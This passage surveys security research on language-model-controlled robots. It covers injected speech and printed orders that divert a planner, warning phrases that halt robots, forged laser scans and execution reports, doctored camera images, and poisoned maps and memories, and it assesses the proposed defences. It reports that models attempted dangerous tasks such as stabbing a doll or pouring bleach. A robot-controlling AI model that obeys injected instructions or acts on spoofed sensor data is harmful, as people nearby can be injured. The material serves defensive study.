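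Burbano and colleagues tested no defences, but they argue that two obvious ones, accepting instructions only from a few known people and ignoring all text, suit only closed settings. The first could work for a household robot, but a vehicle on a public road has to respond to strangers, including construction workers who direct traffic with handheld signs. Ignoring all text would remove much of the reason for using a vision-language model. They conclude that the robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission.

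## Speech and sound

An attacker can inject instructions by speaking near a voice-controlled robot, without using a printed sign or being in the camera's view. Typically, speech-recognition software transcribes what the robot's microphone records, and other software pastes the transcript into the prompt. The transcript leaves out clues about the speaker, such as pitch, accent and tone. Unless another component recognises the voice and adds a label, the planner receives the same text whether the words came from the owner, a visitor or a hidden loudspeaker.

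Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, survey the security of voice-driven agents. They point out that correctly hearing a command doesn't establish who gave it, whether they were addressing the machine, or whether they had the authority to instruct it.

If the owner also gives orders by voice, the owner's task and a stranger's remark can arrive in one stream of text, and the planner can't tell direct injection from indirect. The Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid already on sale, passes voice commands to ChatGPT. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at a hacker congress in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported a successful prompt injection against the robot's language model. According to heise's *39C3*, their sentences got the model to run system commands with root privileges, which give full control of the robot's operating system.

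Some newer models take in sound directly and can pick up information about the speaker's voice, but they don't use it well. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) tested whether such models could tell if two recordings came from the same person. Their equal error rates were typically above 20%. At a rate of 20%, a system accepts one impostor in five and rejects one genuine speaker in five.

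### A garbled order that still worked

Dorzhiev tested the transcript route on his simulated robot, again trying to divert it from zone A to zone B. A text-to-speech service produced one clip of each injected order. The small "base" version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, transcribed each clip once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then received each transcript 30 times, through the text channel that also carries words read from labels and that Dorzhiev's filter inspects.

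A plain order to drop the earlier instructions succeeded in all 30 runs, as did an order disguised as a system message. The third order, which included role markers used by some chat models, succeeded in 29 of 30 runs. In the other run, the planner did not answer within the eight-second limit.

Whisper transcribed that third order badly, with a word error rate of 91.7%. This rate is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the original, so every word counts equally. Dorzhiev's calculation evidently counted punctuation too, since the plain order scored 16.7% although its only listed change was minor punctuation. In the third transcript, the markers had become stray words, but the order to drop the task and the name of the new destination were still there, and the planner needed little else. A harmless clip scored 66.7% because Whisper dropped a whole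 clause, but the robot still went to the right zone.

Dorzhiev concludes that the meaning of an injected order can survive even when its syntax doesn't. The result fits that conclusion, but without its markers the third attack was just another plain order, so the test doesn't show that attacks that depend on exact characters survive speech recognition. As intact text, the third attack had succeeded in only 61 of 100 runs, and 15 of the other runs had timed out. Losing the markers may have helped the attack, but a single clip isn't enough to tell.

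Dorzhiev fixed the transcripts in advance so that variation in speech recognition wouldn't obscure the model's behaviour. This is reasonable for studying the planner, but it doesn't test whether a robot would pick up and transcribe the speech correctly. Whisper received the clips as clean files, with no motor noise, echo, distance or second speaker. The 30 runs also repeated one transcript on a model at its least random setting, so they are weak evidence of how often 30 separate utterances would succeed.

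Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, laid injected speech over a user's voice to attack phone and computer agents whose models take in audio directly. They tried ten ways of making the injected speech hard for people to notice or understand. Averaged over 11 models, the success rate ranged from 5.8% for whispered speech to 81.6% for speech carried on ultrasound. Gemini 3 Pro followed the injected speech in 69.1% of cases overall. In physical tests, inaudible attacks weakened noticeably with distance, while speech in a foreign language weakened less. The percentages may not apply to robots that use transcripts, but they show that injected speech can work even while the user is talking.

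### Stopping a robot with a warning

An attacker may only want the robot to stop working. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) studied short phrases that sound like ordinary safety warnings. A robot that stops when it receives one breaks no rule, because it is supposed to respond to warnings. In computer security, denial of service means making a system unavailable, usually by flooding it with traffic, but here the attacker relies on the meaning of a few words.

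The robot was simulated, and the researchers wrote the warnings directly into the prompt's transcript field instead of playing them as sound. At each decision, the planner also received the task, the conversation so far and a generated picture of a household scene. It then chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up, stopping, alerting a person or acknowledging a message. Steinberg and Gal argue that any speech recogniser would transcribe such short, common phrases faithfully. That seems likely in a quiet room, but they didn't test it.

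Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B were tested with 15 phrases, of which eight were English or Chinese calls to stop and seven were reports of a hazard. An attack counted as successful if the robot halted. Averaged over all conditions, the success rate ranged from 33.9% for a command addressed to the robot to 1.7% for a report of structural damage.

Hazard reports generally worked poorly, and Steinberg and Gal suggest this is because the models could check many of them against the camera image. The most effective report, that the motor was overheating, could not be checked this way and halted the robot in 10.9% of trials. However, a camera can't see a gas leak either, and reporting one halted the robot in only 3.8% of trials.

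The researchers also varied how the operator's commands reached the planner. In one mode, the commands shared an audio log with all other speech, and the warnings succeeded in 6.7% to 12.2% of trials, depending on the model. In another, the log marked the operator as verified and the source of the warning as unknown, and the rates were 4.9% to 14.0%. When the commands arrived as separate text, the rates fell to between 2.2% and 3.9%. (These figures are low because they include weak phrases and defended prompts.) The cause of the drop is unclear because the paper describes the last mode inconsistently. The warning is in the audio log according to the paper's table of modes, but in the operator's text message according to its discussion.

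### Two different warnings

An attacker with a loudspeaker can play more than one phrase. Steinberg and Gal used their six most effective phrases to compare repeating a warning with adding a different one.

| Warnings in the transcript | Gemini | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2% | 64.6% | 38.3% | 70.0% |
| The same one twice | 75.0% | 69.4% | 35.8% | 45.8% |
| Two different ones | 77.5% | 96.7% | 65.8% | 90.0% |
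| The same one three times | 80.0% | 59.4% | 29.2% | 43.3% |
| Three different ones | 98.3% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 90.0% |

Different warnings always worked better than repeated ones, though by less than the paper claims. It describes two different phrases as two to eight times as effective as a repeated one, but in this table the ratio never exceeds two with two different phrases, or three with three different phrases.

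Steinberg and Gal hypothesize that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. They note that safety engineering standards expect systems to do this, but here one attacker had produced all the evidence. When the models halted after two different warnings, 63.0% of their explanations cited at least two kinds of signal, compared with 46.1% after a repeated warning. However, as in the paper-note study, the explanation came after the action and may not show why the model stopped.

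In four-turn conversations with no defence, the robot halted on 24.2% of attacked turns with GPT-5-Nano and 87.0% with Qwen. The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 98.3% for these conversations, but that figure comes from three different warnings at a single decision. It also reports that conversation made Qwen and InternVL three to four times as vulnerable. That comparison uses single-decision rates of 28.2% and 17.6%, but the paper's rates for its five strongest phrases are 84% and 45%, so much of the apparent increase may come from the choice of phrases.

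### Instructions to distrust warnings

Of the seven prompt-level defences Steinberg and Gal describe, six add a rule about audio and one is the ordinary home-assistant prompt, which serves as the undefended baseline. The table gives results for the five strongest phrases. "Any disruption" includes hard stops, alerts to a person, and turns in which the robot only acknowledged the message or waited.

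| Rule in the prompt | Hard stops, average of four models | Any disruption: Gemini / GPT-5-Nano / InternVL / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 77 / 70 / 45 / 96% |
| Act only on a registered voice | 57.8% | 44 / 75 / 59 / 100% |
| Check the warning against the camera image | 30.6% | 31 / 11 / 71 / 86% |
| Slow down and ask a person instead of stopping | 24.2% | 53 / 25 / 34 / 100% |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 21 / 14 / 34 / 100% |
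| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 5 / 27 / 34 / 98% |
| Wait for three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 39 / 5 / 32 / 87% |

The researchers conclude that defences "change the form of disruption, not its fact". Their clearest example is Qwen, which, when told to distrust all audio, halted in only 10% of trials but acknowledged the warning in another 88%, using up a turn each time. But they report that the attack increased disruption by 31.5 percentage points, which implies that Qwen failed to advance its task in about two thirds of trials even without a warning.

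The conclusion is also too broad for the other models, since disruption fell to about 5% for Gemini under the distrust rule and for GPT-5-Nano under the three-warning rule. The measure counts some sensible behaviour as a successful attack, because most owners would want a robot to alert someone to a reported gas leak.

The three-warning rule has a weakness, because a loudspeaker can easily play three warnings in five seconds. The paper doesn't report how the rule performed against several warnings. Under the rule, a person with a hand in the gripper would have to call out three times before the robot stopped.

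### The cost of ignoring a real warning

A real warning and a false one can produce the same transcript. If the danger is out of the camera's view, the rest of the prompt may be the same as well. The planner then cannot tell them apart, so its probability of stopping, *p*, is the same in both cases. The rate of false stops is *p*, and the rate of missed warnings is 1 − *p*. A prompt that makes the planner more sceptical lowers *p*, which reduces false stops but increases missed warnings by the same amount.

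In Steinberg and Gal's tests, the distrust rule reduced stops from 67.6% to 11.7%. A person shouting one of these phrases to warn of a danger the camera couldn't see would therefore also have stopped the robot only 11.7% of the time. Even without the rule, about a third of such shouts would have failed. A planner that misses this many direct calls to stop can't serve as a robot's emergency stop, even when no one is attacking it.

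The researchers report that under the distrust rule, all four models kept less than 7% of their response to real hazards, and GPT-5-Nano kept 0.6%. However, they barely explain how they measured this response, and they give no comparable breakdown for the other rules. Their claim that every effective defence also suppresses the response to real hazards therefore depends more on the argument above than on measurement.

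Weaker safety training wouldn't solve the problem. A version of Qwen that others had modified to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests halted in 14.5% of attacks, compared with 13.8% for the original. It also disrupted its own tasks much more often when there was no attack.

### Voices, buttons and other sensors

Steinberg and Gal propose moving the decision out of the prompt by using voice verification during speech recognition, hardware interlocks that can stop the machine independently of the language model, and separate safety classifiers. They tested none of these, but their results and the work on speaker recognition give some indication of what each could do.

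**Speaker verification** has to happen while the data still includes the voice. The registered-voice rule did little because it required the planner to check a voice it had never received. Labels from earlier software cut InternVL's rate from 11.8% to 4.9% but slightly raised Gemini's and Qwen's. A stricter design would remove unverified commands before they reached the planner. That would require recognizing speakers reliably across a noisy room, and *SpeakerLLM* (2026), which builds speaker verification into an audio language model, leaves real noisy and distant recordings to future work.

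Liu and colleagues tested a defence that needs no registered voices. It separates overlapping speech and blocks the input if a second voice says something meaningful. This reduced the success of ultrasonic attacks from 81.6% to 34.0% and of foreign-language attacks from 72.4% to 29.0%. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless commands amid street, station, bus or park noise, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting. Liu and colleagues also expect it to be less reliable against cloned voices or recordings of the user.

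Speaker verification has a more basic problem in emergencies, when a visitor or a child must also be able to stop the robot. If a bystander shouts a warning while the owner is talking, verification blocks it as a second voice. It therefore suits orders that give the robot a new task better than orders to stop. It also offers no protection if an attacker controls the online speech-recognition service, because the attacker can change the transcript after any check on the voice. Steinberg and Gal consider controlling this service the most scalable form of the attack.

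A separate emergency stop, such as a button that cuts power to the motors, would let people halt the robot without involving the planner. Designers could then make the planner more sceptical of speech at less risk. An attacker could still press the button, but only in person. A person pinned out of reach of the button could only shout. A simple detector that stopped the motors whenever it heard a shout would help that person, but a loudspeaker could trigger it too.

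**Confirmation by another sensor** works when the warning makes a claim the sensor can check. A temperature reading could show whether a motor was overheating, but the planner in these tests had none. The camera rule reduced hard stops from 71% to 13% for Gemini and from 70% to 10% for GPT-5-Nano, but raised them from 45% to 71% for InternVL. Ordinary software that compares sensor readings might be more consistent than a prompt asking the model to compare them. But a bare order to stop contains no claim to check, and an attacker who can falsify range readings can halt the robot without using sound.

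A robot could also stop at once on any warning, check its other sensors, and resume after a few seconds if they found nothing. An attacker could then cause only short interruptions, although they could use a loudspeaker to cause many. The most similar rule that Steinberg and Gal tested, slowing down and asking a person, gave disruption rates of 25% to 100%, but they scored the robot's choice of action, not the time it lost. But if the hazard were real and none of the robot's sensors could detect it, the robot would start moving again while the person was still in danger.

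## False sensor readings and false reports of what happened

An attacker can make a range sensor report an obstacle that doesn't exist or miss one that does, even though the sensor only measures distances and can't carry instructions. Forged reports about the robot's own actions can mislead the planner in the same way.

### An invented wall

Dorzhiev tested false range readings on his simulated robot. The robot's software normally handles a laser scan in five steps:

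1. The scanner delivers 360 distances covering the full circle around the robot.
2. A program sorts them into eight sectors (front, front-right, right and so on) and keeps only the shortest distance in each.
3. The same program puts the result into words, with each sector described as clear or close.
4. A second program pastes this description into the system prompt, the part of the prompt that normally holds the designer's standing instructions.
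5. The planner answers with an action, such as moving forward, turning left or stopping, and the second program converts the answer into a velocity command.

The attacker interferes only at the first step, by publishing fake scans ten times a second on the ROS 2 topic that carries the scanner's data. Ordinary code on the robot then writes the false description, so the attacker can change what it reports about each sector but can't add a sentence of their own. Dorzhiev's filter doesn't inspect this part of the prompt.

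| Invented scan | Description in the prompt | Planner's answer | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m in every direction (baseline) | All eight sectors clear | Move forward | – |
| 0.3 m in front, 3.5 m elsewhere | Front close, the rest clear | Turn left | 30 of 30 |
| 0.3 m in every direction | All eight sectors close | Stop | 30 of 30 |
| 3.5 m in front, 0.3 m elsewhere | Front clear, the other seven close | Stop | 30 of 30 |

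The planner, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave the answer the attacker wanted in all 90 attacked runs.

The second step makes the attack easier than this test suggests. If the sectors are equal, each contains 45 readings, and a single false reading is enough to make the whole sector count as close. Dorzhiev falsified entire sectors, but eight false readings, one in each sector, would have produced the same description as 360, unless the software discarded isolated readings first.

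Attackers who have no network access have to deceive the scanner itself. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) cites experiments in which laser signals created phantom obstacles and affected a driving system's decisions. It adds that false GPS signals, altered landmarks and doctored maps can make a robot misjudge its position and plan a route through an unsafe area. Another survey, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), lists a study, *Phantom Menace*, that injected physical signals into the sensors of vision-language-action models, in simulation and on a real robot. These models turn images and an instruction directly into movements, without a separate planner that writes out steps.

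### What the 90 runs show about language models

The 90 runs cover only three situations, each repeated 30 times on one model at its least random setting. They show that the planner reacted consistently to these descriptions, but provide little evidence of how it would react to others.

Dorzhiev's attacker could also have commanded the motors directly. Dorzhiev defends the test because deception is stealthier and because it shows whether the planner checks a sensor report against other evidence. He takes the attack's 100% success rate as a sign that it doesn't.

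The test was worth running, but its result doesn't settle the question. Dorzhiev ran it without live sensor data from the simulator, and he describes no camera image or earlier scan in the same prompt. The model therefore seems to have had no other account of its surroundings to check the scan against. If it never received a description of the empty room, it couldn't have detected that the walls were new. A better test would include a contradictory image or an earlier scan, and count how often the planner flagged the new scan as doubtful.

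A conventional planner would also have turned away from a false obstacle 30 cm ahead, and would have stopped if false obstacles surrounded it. Only the result of the last variant seems specific to the language model, because the robot stopped even though the description listed the front as clear. Dorzhiev attributes this to a "boxed-in rule" in the model that outweighs one clear sector, and calls it a threshold effect. But he doesn't include the system prompt, so it's unclear whether the designer supplied such a rule. He also tested only one mixture of clear and close sectors with the front open, which isn't enough to locate a threshold.

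Stopping may have been correct. If the front sector covers 45 degrees, centred on the direction of travel, the nearest false obstacles on either side of it are about 23 cm apart (2 × 30 cm × sin 22.5°), and the simulated robot, a TurtleBot3 Waffle, is about 31 cm wide. A conventional planner that compared the gap with the robot's width would also have stopped. The language model probably didn't stop for that reason, because it had sector labels instead of a map.

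An engineer can read a conventional planner's stopping rule in its code, but has to test a language model to find its rule, and rewording the prompt may change that rule. A language model is also often responsible for refusing dangerous orders, which a conventional route planner never does. Whether it refuses depends on the facts in its prompt, so an attacker who changes those facts may be able to prevent the refusal.

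All three variants invented obstacles, and none hid a real one. Hiding an obstacle could do more damage, because the robot might hit someone instead of just losing time to a needless stop. In the baseline, the planner ordered the robot forward when the description reported eight clear sectors. If an attacker sent that description to a robot in front of a staircase, the planner would have no reason to stop, and a plan checker that used the same scan would have no reason to reject the plan.

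### Interception on the way to a cloud model

If the planner runs in the cloud, an attacker on the connection, known as a man in the middle, can change the scene description, the images or the execution report at every step.

The attacker doesn't have to change the user's order. Huang and colleagues point out in their survey that the safety of a robot's action depends on its surroundings, since a command to move forward may be harmless in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person. Removing the person from the scene description could therefore make an ordinary order dangerous.

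Encryption normally prevents this kind of interception, because the robot checks the server's certificate before sending any data. To bypass it, an attacker needs a robot whose software skips the check, or control of a machine the robot trusts, such as an office gateway that decrypts traffic to inspect it. The attack also leaves evidence, because the prompt sent in the robot's log differs from the prompt received in the model provider's log. An operator would have to compare the logs to notice, and the robot may already have moved by then.

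### Altered and blurred camera images

Robocurve, an American company that tests robot safety, measured how doctored images affect whether a model refuses a task. Its RoboSpoof test of November 2026 covered two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google, all at their highest reasoning settings. According to Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026), each model controlled two robot arms using images from three low-resolution cameras. The researchers gave each model five dangerous tasks: stabbing a baby doll, putting a power strip in water, pouring water into a toaster, mixing two hazardous chemicals, and pouring a drink that was really bleach.

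The researchers ran every task with the original images, with blurred ones that imitated a poor lens, and with images that an AI tool had altered to hide the danger. In the altered images, the doll became an apple, the toaster became a pot, and the chemicals had the labels of ordinary drinks. Each model repeated each task 12 times per condition, for a total of 300 trials per condition. The models attempted the dangerous action in 81 trials with the original images (27%), 263 with the blurred ones (88%) and 291 with the altered ones (97%), according to ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする* (2026).

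The 97% is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that is told to stab the object on the table and sees an apple has no reason to refuse. This condition mainly confirms that a model can't refuse to do harm that its images conceal. An attacker would also need access to the images somewhere between the camera and the model, and a user who gives a suitable order.

The blurred images are more worrying because they only removed detail and showed the models nothing reassuring. The models still went ahead in 88% of trials, despite instructions not to carry out harmful tasks. A cautious worker who couldn't make out what was on the table would look more closely before using a knife. Grease on a lens could have a similar effect without any attacker.

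Doctored images can only make a difference where a model would otherwise refuse, and models don't always refuse when the images are unaltered. In September, Robocurve ran a related test, RoboHarm, with unaltered images. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted the dangerous action in 158 of 160 trials, excluding a task that involved stabbing a doll. Fable refused the doll task all 20 times, and Astra never did. The November test had partly different tasks and more models, and either could help to explain why its models attempted far fewer dangerous actions with unaltered images.

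Both tests counted attempts, and a robot may not be able to finish what it attempts. In RoboHarm, Fable completed 34 of the 80 tasks it attempted, and Astra completed 60 of 97.

### Accurate images of a dangerous layout

Some attackers may not need to falsify anything. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who only moves objects already in the room, each by at most half a metre, before the robot starts work. The camera shows the new arrangement accurately, but an action that was safe before can now cause harm. For example, a robot told to clear a desk can safely remove a book, but if someone has placed a heavy object on top of the book, the same movement makes that object fall.

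The researchers built 143 scene templates, each with a safe version, a version containing a trap, and a control. In the control, they moved the same objects without creating a hazard, for instance by putting the heavy object beside the book. The trap had to stay stable for 30 simulated seconds without the robot and cause harm when the robot performed the usual action.

They tested seven systems, none of them the kind of language-model planner discussed so far. Four were vision-language-action models, one was an older controller that learns movements from demonstrations, and two were world models, which predict how a scene will develop. Depending on the system, 79% to 93% of trap scenes ended in harm, compared with at most 1.4% of control scenes. The systems completed 80% to 96% of the safe tasks, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain the harm. In more than 90% of the pairs of safe and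 trap scenes, the robot's first eight actions were identical in both scenes.

Human evaluators could tell hazardous scenes from safe ones, with a balanced accuracy of 95.7% on 30 sampled scenes. Three of the systems also caused harm on real robots, in 82.4% of 420 trap trials and 1.2% of control trials.

Some trap categories fit the described attacker better than others. Traps in which one object supports another fit the description, and in simulation they caused harm in 85% to 95% of trials. Some other categories depend on how fast the robot moves, how firmly it grips an object, or whether it puts plastic into a hot pan or a microwave, and it's hard to see how moving the objects alone could create those dangers.

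A language-model planner might do better, since it can reason in words about what will happen if it removes the book. But it can do this only if it is told in its prompt which objects rest on which. The object list in the 2022 kitchen experiments only named the objects in view. Such a list would be the same for the safe desk and the trapped one, so the planner would have no basis for treating them differently.

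Liu and colleagues also trained a vision-language model to predict from the scene and the proposed action whether the action would cause harm, and to block it if so. On the real robots, this guard reduced harm from 82.4% to 19.5% of trap trials. It was least effective when an object stood in the arm's path, with harm still occurring in 35% to 50% of those trials. Overall, the robots completed nearly as many safe tasks with the guard (58.3%) as without it (59.0%), although one model's completion rate fell by almost six percentage points.

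### Forged reports of success and failure

A closed-loop planner also relies on reports about its own actions, such as the "success: no" after the robot tried to pick up the apple. No published study seems to have tested an attack that forges these reports, so the effects described here are inferred from how the loops work, and their frequency has not been measured.

An attacker on an open ROS 2 network could publish a false report in the same way as a false scan. Interfering with the kitchen robot's camera could have the same effect.

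The harm a forged report does depends on the action. A planner that retries after "failed" and moves on after "done" would behave roughly as follows.

| Action | Forged "failed" after a success | Forged "done" after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | The robot pushes a closed drawer and loses time | The drawer stays open |
| Pour a glass of water | The robot pours again and the glass overflows | The robot serves an empty glass |
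| Press a button that switches a hob on or off | The second press turns the hob back on | The hob stays on |

Repeating an action does little damage if the second attempt changes nothing, as with the drawer, but it is dangerous when each attempt adds to or reverses the effect of the last. A designer can identify such actions in advance and require the robot to check the state of the glass or the hob before trying again.

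Reports are sometimes wrong without an attacker. The recognition errors in the kitchen tests aren't error rates for success verdicts, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how accidental errors differ from forged ones. Suppose each attempt succeeds 80% of the time, the detector is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, and every retry starts afresh. The planner then receives "done" after 74% of attempts:

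0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The planner needs about 1.35 attempts per step on average. It leaves 2.7% of steps unfinished (0.02 / 0.74), so a plan with five steps has about a 13% chance of having at least one unfinished step. If an attacker forges "done" every time, the planner never retries, and that chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If the attacker forges "failed" every time, the planner never gets past the first step unless it gives up or changes the plan.

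Accidental errors affect important and unimportant steps alike, but a careful attacker would wait for an important step, such as turning off the hob, and forge only that report. Anyone reading the log would take the single false report for an ordinary detector error.

A simple retry program can only repeat a failed action or give up, but a language-model planner can invent a new plan, so forged failures have more influence over it. For example, if there are five drinks on a counter and an attacker falsely reports that the robot couldn't grasp four of them, the planner may choose the fifth. The attacker would have steered the robot to a particular object without giving it any instruction.

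Error messages give an attacker even more opportunity to influence the plan. After a forged error, the model in BrainBody-LLM would have to explain a failure that never happened and then base its next plan on that explanation. In CoPAL, an attacker could put the action they want in the suggested fix, where the planner normally receives advice.

### Checking the sender, other sensors and earlier readings

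Several defences apply before false data reaches the planner. The most direct against Dorzhiev's attack is SROS2, the security tooling for ROS 2. It gives each program a cryptographic identity and a list of the topics it may publish to or read from, and it can encrypt the messages. A rogue program without valid credentials can't publish range readings, execution reports or motor commands. Dorzhiev recommends SROS2 as a straightforward fix but didn't test it. SROS2 rejects a forged message before it is turned into text, so it should block an unauthorised sender equally well whatever kind of planner the robot uses.

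SROS2 checks who sent a message but not whether its content is true. It can't detect phantom points that a laser creates in a genuine scanner's readings, or false readings sent by an attacker who has taken over the scanner's program and its credentials. Dorzhiev includes compromised onboard programs among his attackers, so SROS2 protects against only some of them. Careless permissions can also weaken the protection, for example if every program on the robot may publish range readings. SROS2 also doesn't protect the internet connection to a cloud model, which needs its own encryption and certificate checks.

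Comparing sensors can expose some of the false readings that SROS2 lets through. If the scanner reports a wall 30 cm away and the camera shows an empty corridor, one of them is wrong. Sensors can also disagree without an attack, because a camera works badly in the dark and a scanner may miss glass. *From bits to atoms* warns that combining sensors improves robustness but also creates new attack surfaces. An attacker who can write to several topics could forge matching readings on all of them.

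The check also needs a rule for what to do when the sensors disagree. Stopping is usually the safe choice, but in two of Dorzhiev's three variants the attacker wanted the robot to stop. In those two, the check would only help if it also alerted someone or let the robot continue slowly using its other sensors. It would be more useful against an attack that hides an obstacle, since a needless stop is better than a collision.

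The closest test with language-model planners is Steinberg and Gal's camera rule for spoken warnings. Its results were mixed, which is a reason to do the comparison in ordinary software instead.

**Consistency over time** can expose forged readings because surroundings can't change arbitrarily fast. If a robot in an open room received Dorzhiev's fully blocked scan, every distance would fall from 3.5 to 0.3 m between scans. At ten scans a second, the walls would have to approach at 32 metres a second, so software could easily reject the scan. A working scanner would also keep publishing genuine readings alongside the forged ones, so the distances would jump back and forth unless the attacker stopped the scanner's messages. Dorzhiev's test had no genuine readings, so it doesn't show how the planner would react to conflicting ones.

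An attacker who knows the speed limit can stay within it. If the false walls closed in at a walking pace of 1.5 metres a second, they would reach the robot in a little over two seconds. A strict limit can also reject real events, since the distance in one direction drops suddenly when a person steps out of a doorway. A limit on the whole scan is less likely to do this than a limit on a single sector, but an attacker could stay within it by inventing one person in front of the robot. Dorzhiev did not test any check of this kind with his planner.

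None of these checks detects a real object that someone has placed to deceive the robot. A cardboard box left in a corridor passes because the scanner and the camera both detect it, their readings come from authenticated programs, and the box stays where it is. Liu and colleagues' rearranged desks would pass for the same reason. A printed sign also passes, because the camera records it correctly.

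Execution reports are easier to check than reports about the wider surroundings, because the robot can measure what it has just done in several ways. After a grasp, the gap between the gripper's fingers and the load on the arm both indicate whether it is holding something. Software could compare these measurements with the reported result and ask a person if they don't match. It could also limit retries, so that the task would end early instead of looping endlessly. But if a single compromised program supplied the finger position, the load and the result, it could make all three consistent, and the comparison would miss the false report.

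## How injected feedback lasts across steps and spreads between robots

A closed-loop planner runs again after every action, so an injected instruction that has no effect at one step may work at a later one. An instruction that does work may continue to influence the plan after its source, such as a sign, has been removed. When robots share a prompt, a memory or a map, text that reaches one robot can also change what another does.

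### Three ways an injection can last

Suppose a kitchen robot reads an injected note on the counter at the second step of its task. If the note stays there, the software adds its text to the prompt again every time the camera captures the counter, until someone removes the note or the robot moves elsewhere.

Injected text can also stay in the prompt after the note is gone. If the prompt keeps all its earlier lines, as the 2022 kitchen prompt did, the robot only has to read the note once for its text to appear in every later call, until the task ends or the software drops old lines. The prompt also keeps the planner's own output, so if the planner followed the note at step 2, later calls continue from a record of the robot already following it.

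The third way is for the model to write the injection into a memory in its own words. *LLaMAR* (Orozco, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) describes a planning system with such a memory for several household robots. At each step, the model notes whatever it considers important about the scene, and the software adds the note to later prompts. If "this shelf is wet" is written on a piece of paper, for instance, the memory may then state that the shelf is wet without recording the source. A filter that looks for the original wording may miss the note, and the planner has little basis for doubting a statement that looks like its own observation.

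Prompt history normally disappears when the task ends, but a long-term memory can carry an injection into tasks that other users set on later days. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, measures how often the attacker's intended behaviour recurs in later tasks.

According to *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), an attack through long-term memory succeeds only if the system stores the attacker's meaning, retrieves it when a later request comes in, and acts on it. In a hypothetical case where the system stores 80% of injections, retrieves half of those and acts on half of what it retrieves, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. A study that starts with injections already in memory would report a 25% success rate.

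### Repeated exposure

Even a small chance of compliance adds up over enough calls. Suppose a planner follows a certain kind of sign in 5% of calls. If the calls were independent, the chance that it would comply at least once in 20 calls would be 64%:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

After 50 calls, it would be 92%.

But calls on the same scene are not independent, because the sign, the model and most of the prompt are the same each time. Whatever kept the sign from working at first will probably keep it from working at the next call. In the fruit-sorting tests, the carrot note worked either always or never with most combinations of model and command, so repeating those calls would have changed nothing.

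An average of 5% per call can therefore lead to very different totals.

| How the 5% average comes about | Chance of at least one success in 20 calls |
|---|---|
| Every sign works in 5% of calls, independently | 64% |
| One sign in ten works in half of all calls, the others never | 10% |
| One sign in twenty works in every call, the others never | 5% |

Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, found this kind of dependence on a real robot, though without an attacker. A four-legged Spot robot returned to places where it had once seen an object, and a vision-language model checked whether the object was still there. Checks from nearby positions often gave the same result, including the same mistake. The researchers therefore count a second failure to find the object as new evidence only if the robot has moved at least half a metre or turned at least 20 degrees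 since the first. They regard this as a practical rule that does not guarantee independence.

The risk also changes from call to call as a robot moves, because a sign becomes easier to read as the robot approaches. The robot's chance of complying at least once is at least as high as its chance on the call where the sign is easiest to read, and the drone tests showed that new images may not correct an early mistake. The most reliable way to measure the risk is to run whole tasks and count those in which the robot complied at any point.

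One successful injection matters more if it causes an action the robot can't undo, such as breaking a mug, than if it sends the robot toward the wrong zone, because the robot can turn around the next time it calls the language model.

### Poisoned maps and memories

Many robots' memory includes a map of the objects they have seen, and a false label on that map works like lasting context poisoning.

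In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested this in a household simulator. The robot had to find an object the user named, pick it up and deliver it. The researchers put a sticker with the object's name nearer to the robot's starting point than the real object was. CLIP, a model that compares images with words, misidentified the sticker as the object, and the software wrote that label into a three-dimensional map. Later steps used the label from the map without rechecking it.

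In 40 of 59 episodes, the robot picked up the wrong object, usually the sticker. In several of these, it saw the sticker, explored for some seconds, and then returned for it based only on the map.

The robot's original recogniser didn't respond to written words, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to represent other robots that use it. Without an attack, the robot got as far as the final placement in only 59 of 1,199 episodes, which is why the test is so small. A fixed program chose the robot's steps, not a language model. A language-model planner whose object list came from the same map would receive the same false entry, but they did not test one.

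Shrote and colleagues' robot has a rule that would limit such an attack. After one failed check, the robot stops using a remembered sighting as a destination. It keeps the memory and doesn't conclude that the object has gone, and a later confirmed sighting restores the memory to full use. In three paired decisions on the Spot, a version without this rule chose the outdated location every time, while the version with the rule chose to explore elsewhere. If an attacker had removed the sticker, the rule would stop the robot from repeatedly returning to the same place. A sticker that was still there might pass the check and stay in memory.

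Most of the evidence on memory poisoning comes from software agents. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 50.46% across two such agents. Attacks succeeded more often when an agent read and wrote its memory more freely, and existing defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that anything an agent observes is open to attack if it can influence what the agent stores. For a robot, that includes everything its sensors pick up.

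Few studies examine robots themselves. Only four of the 58 attack records in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* directly cover the stored state that planners use, such as maps, object relations and execution feedback. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a poisoned personal memory could make a robot repeat an unsafe action. One of its examples, AgentPoison, planted backdoor entries in the memories of several agents, including one for autonomous driving. That attack differs from injected feedback, as does the one in *Silent Sabotage* (2026), where a backdoor exploits a walking robot's memory of its recent actions.

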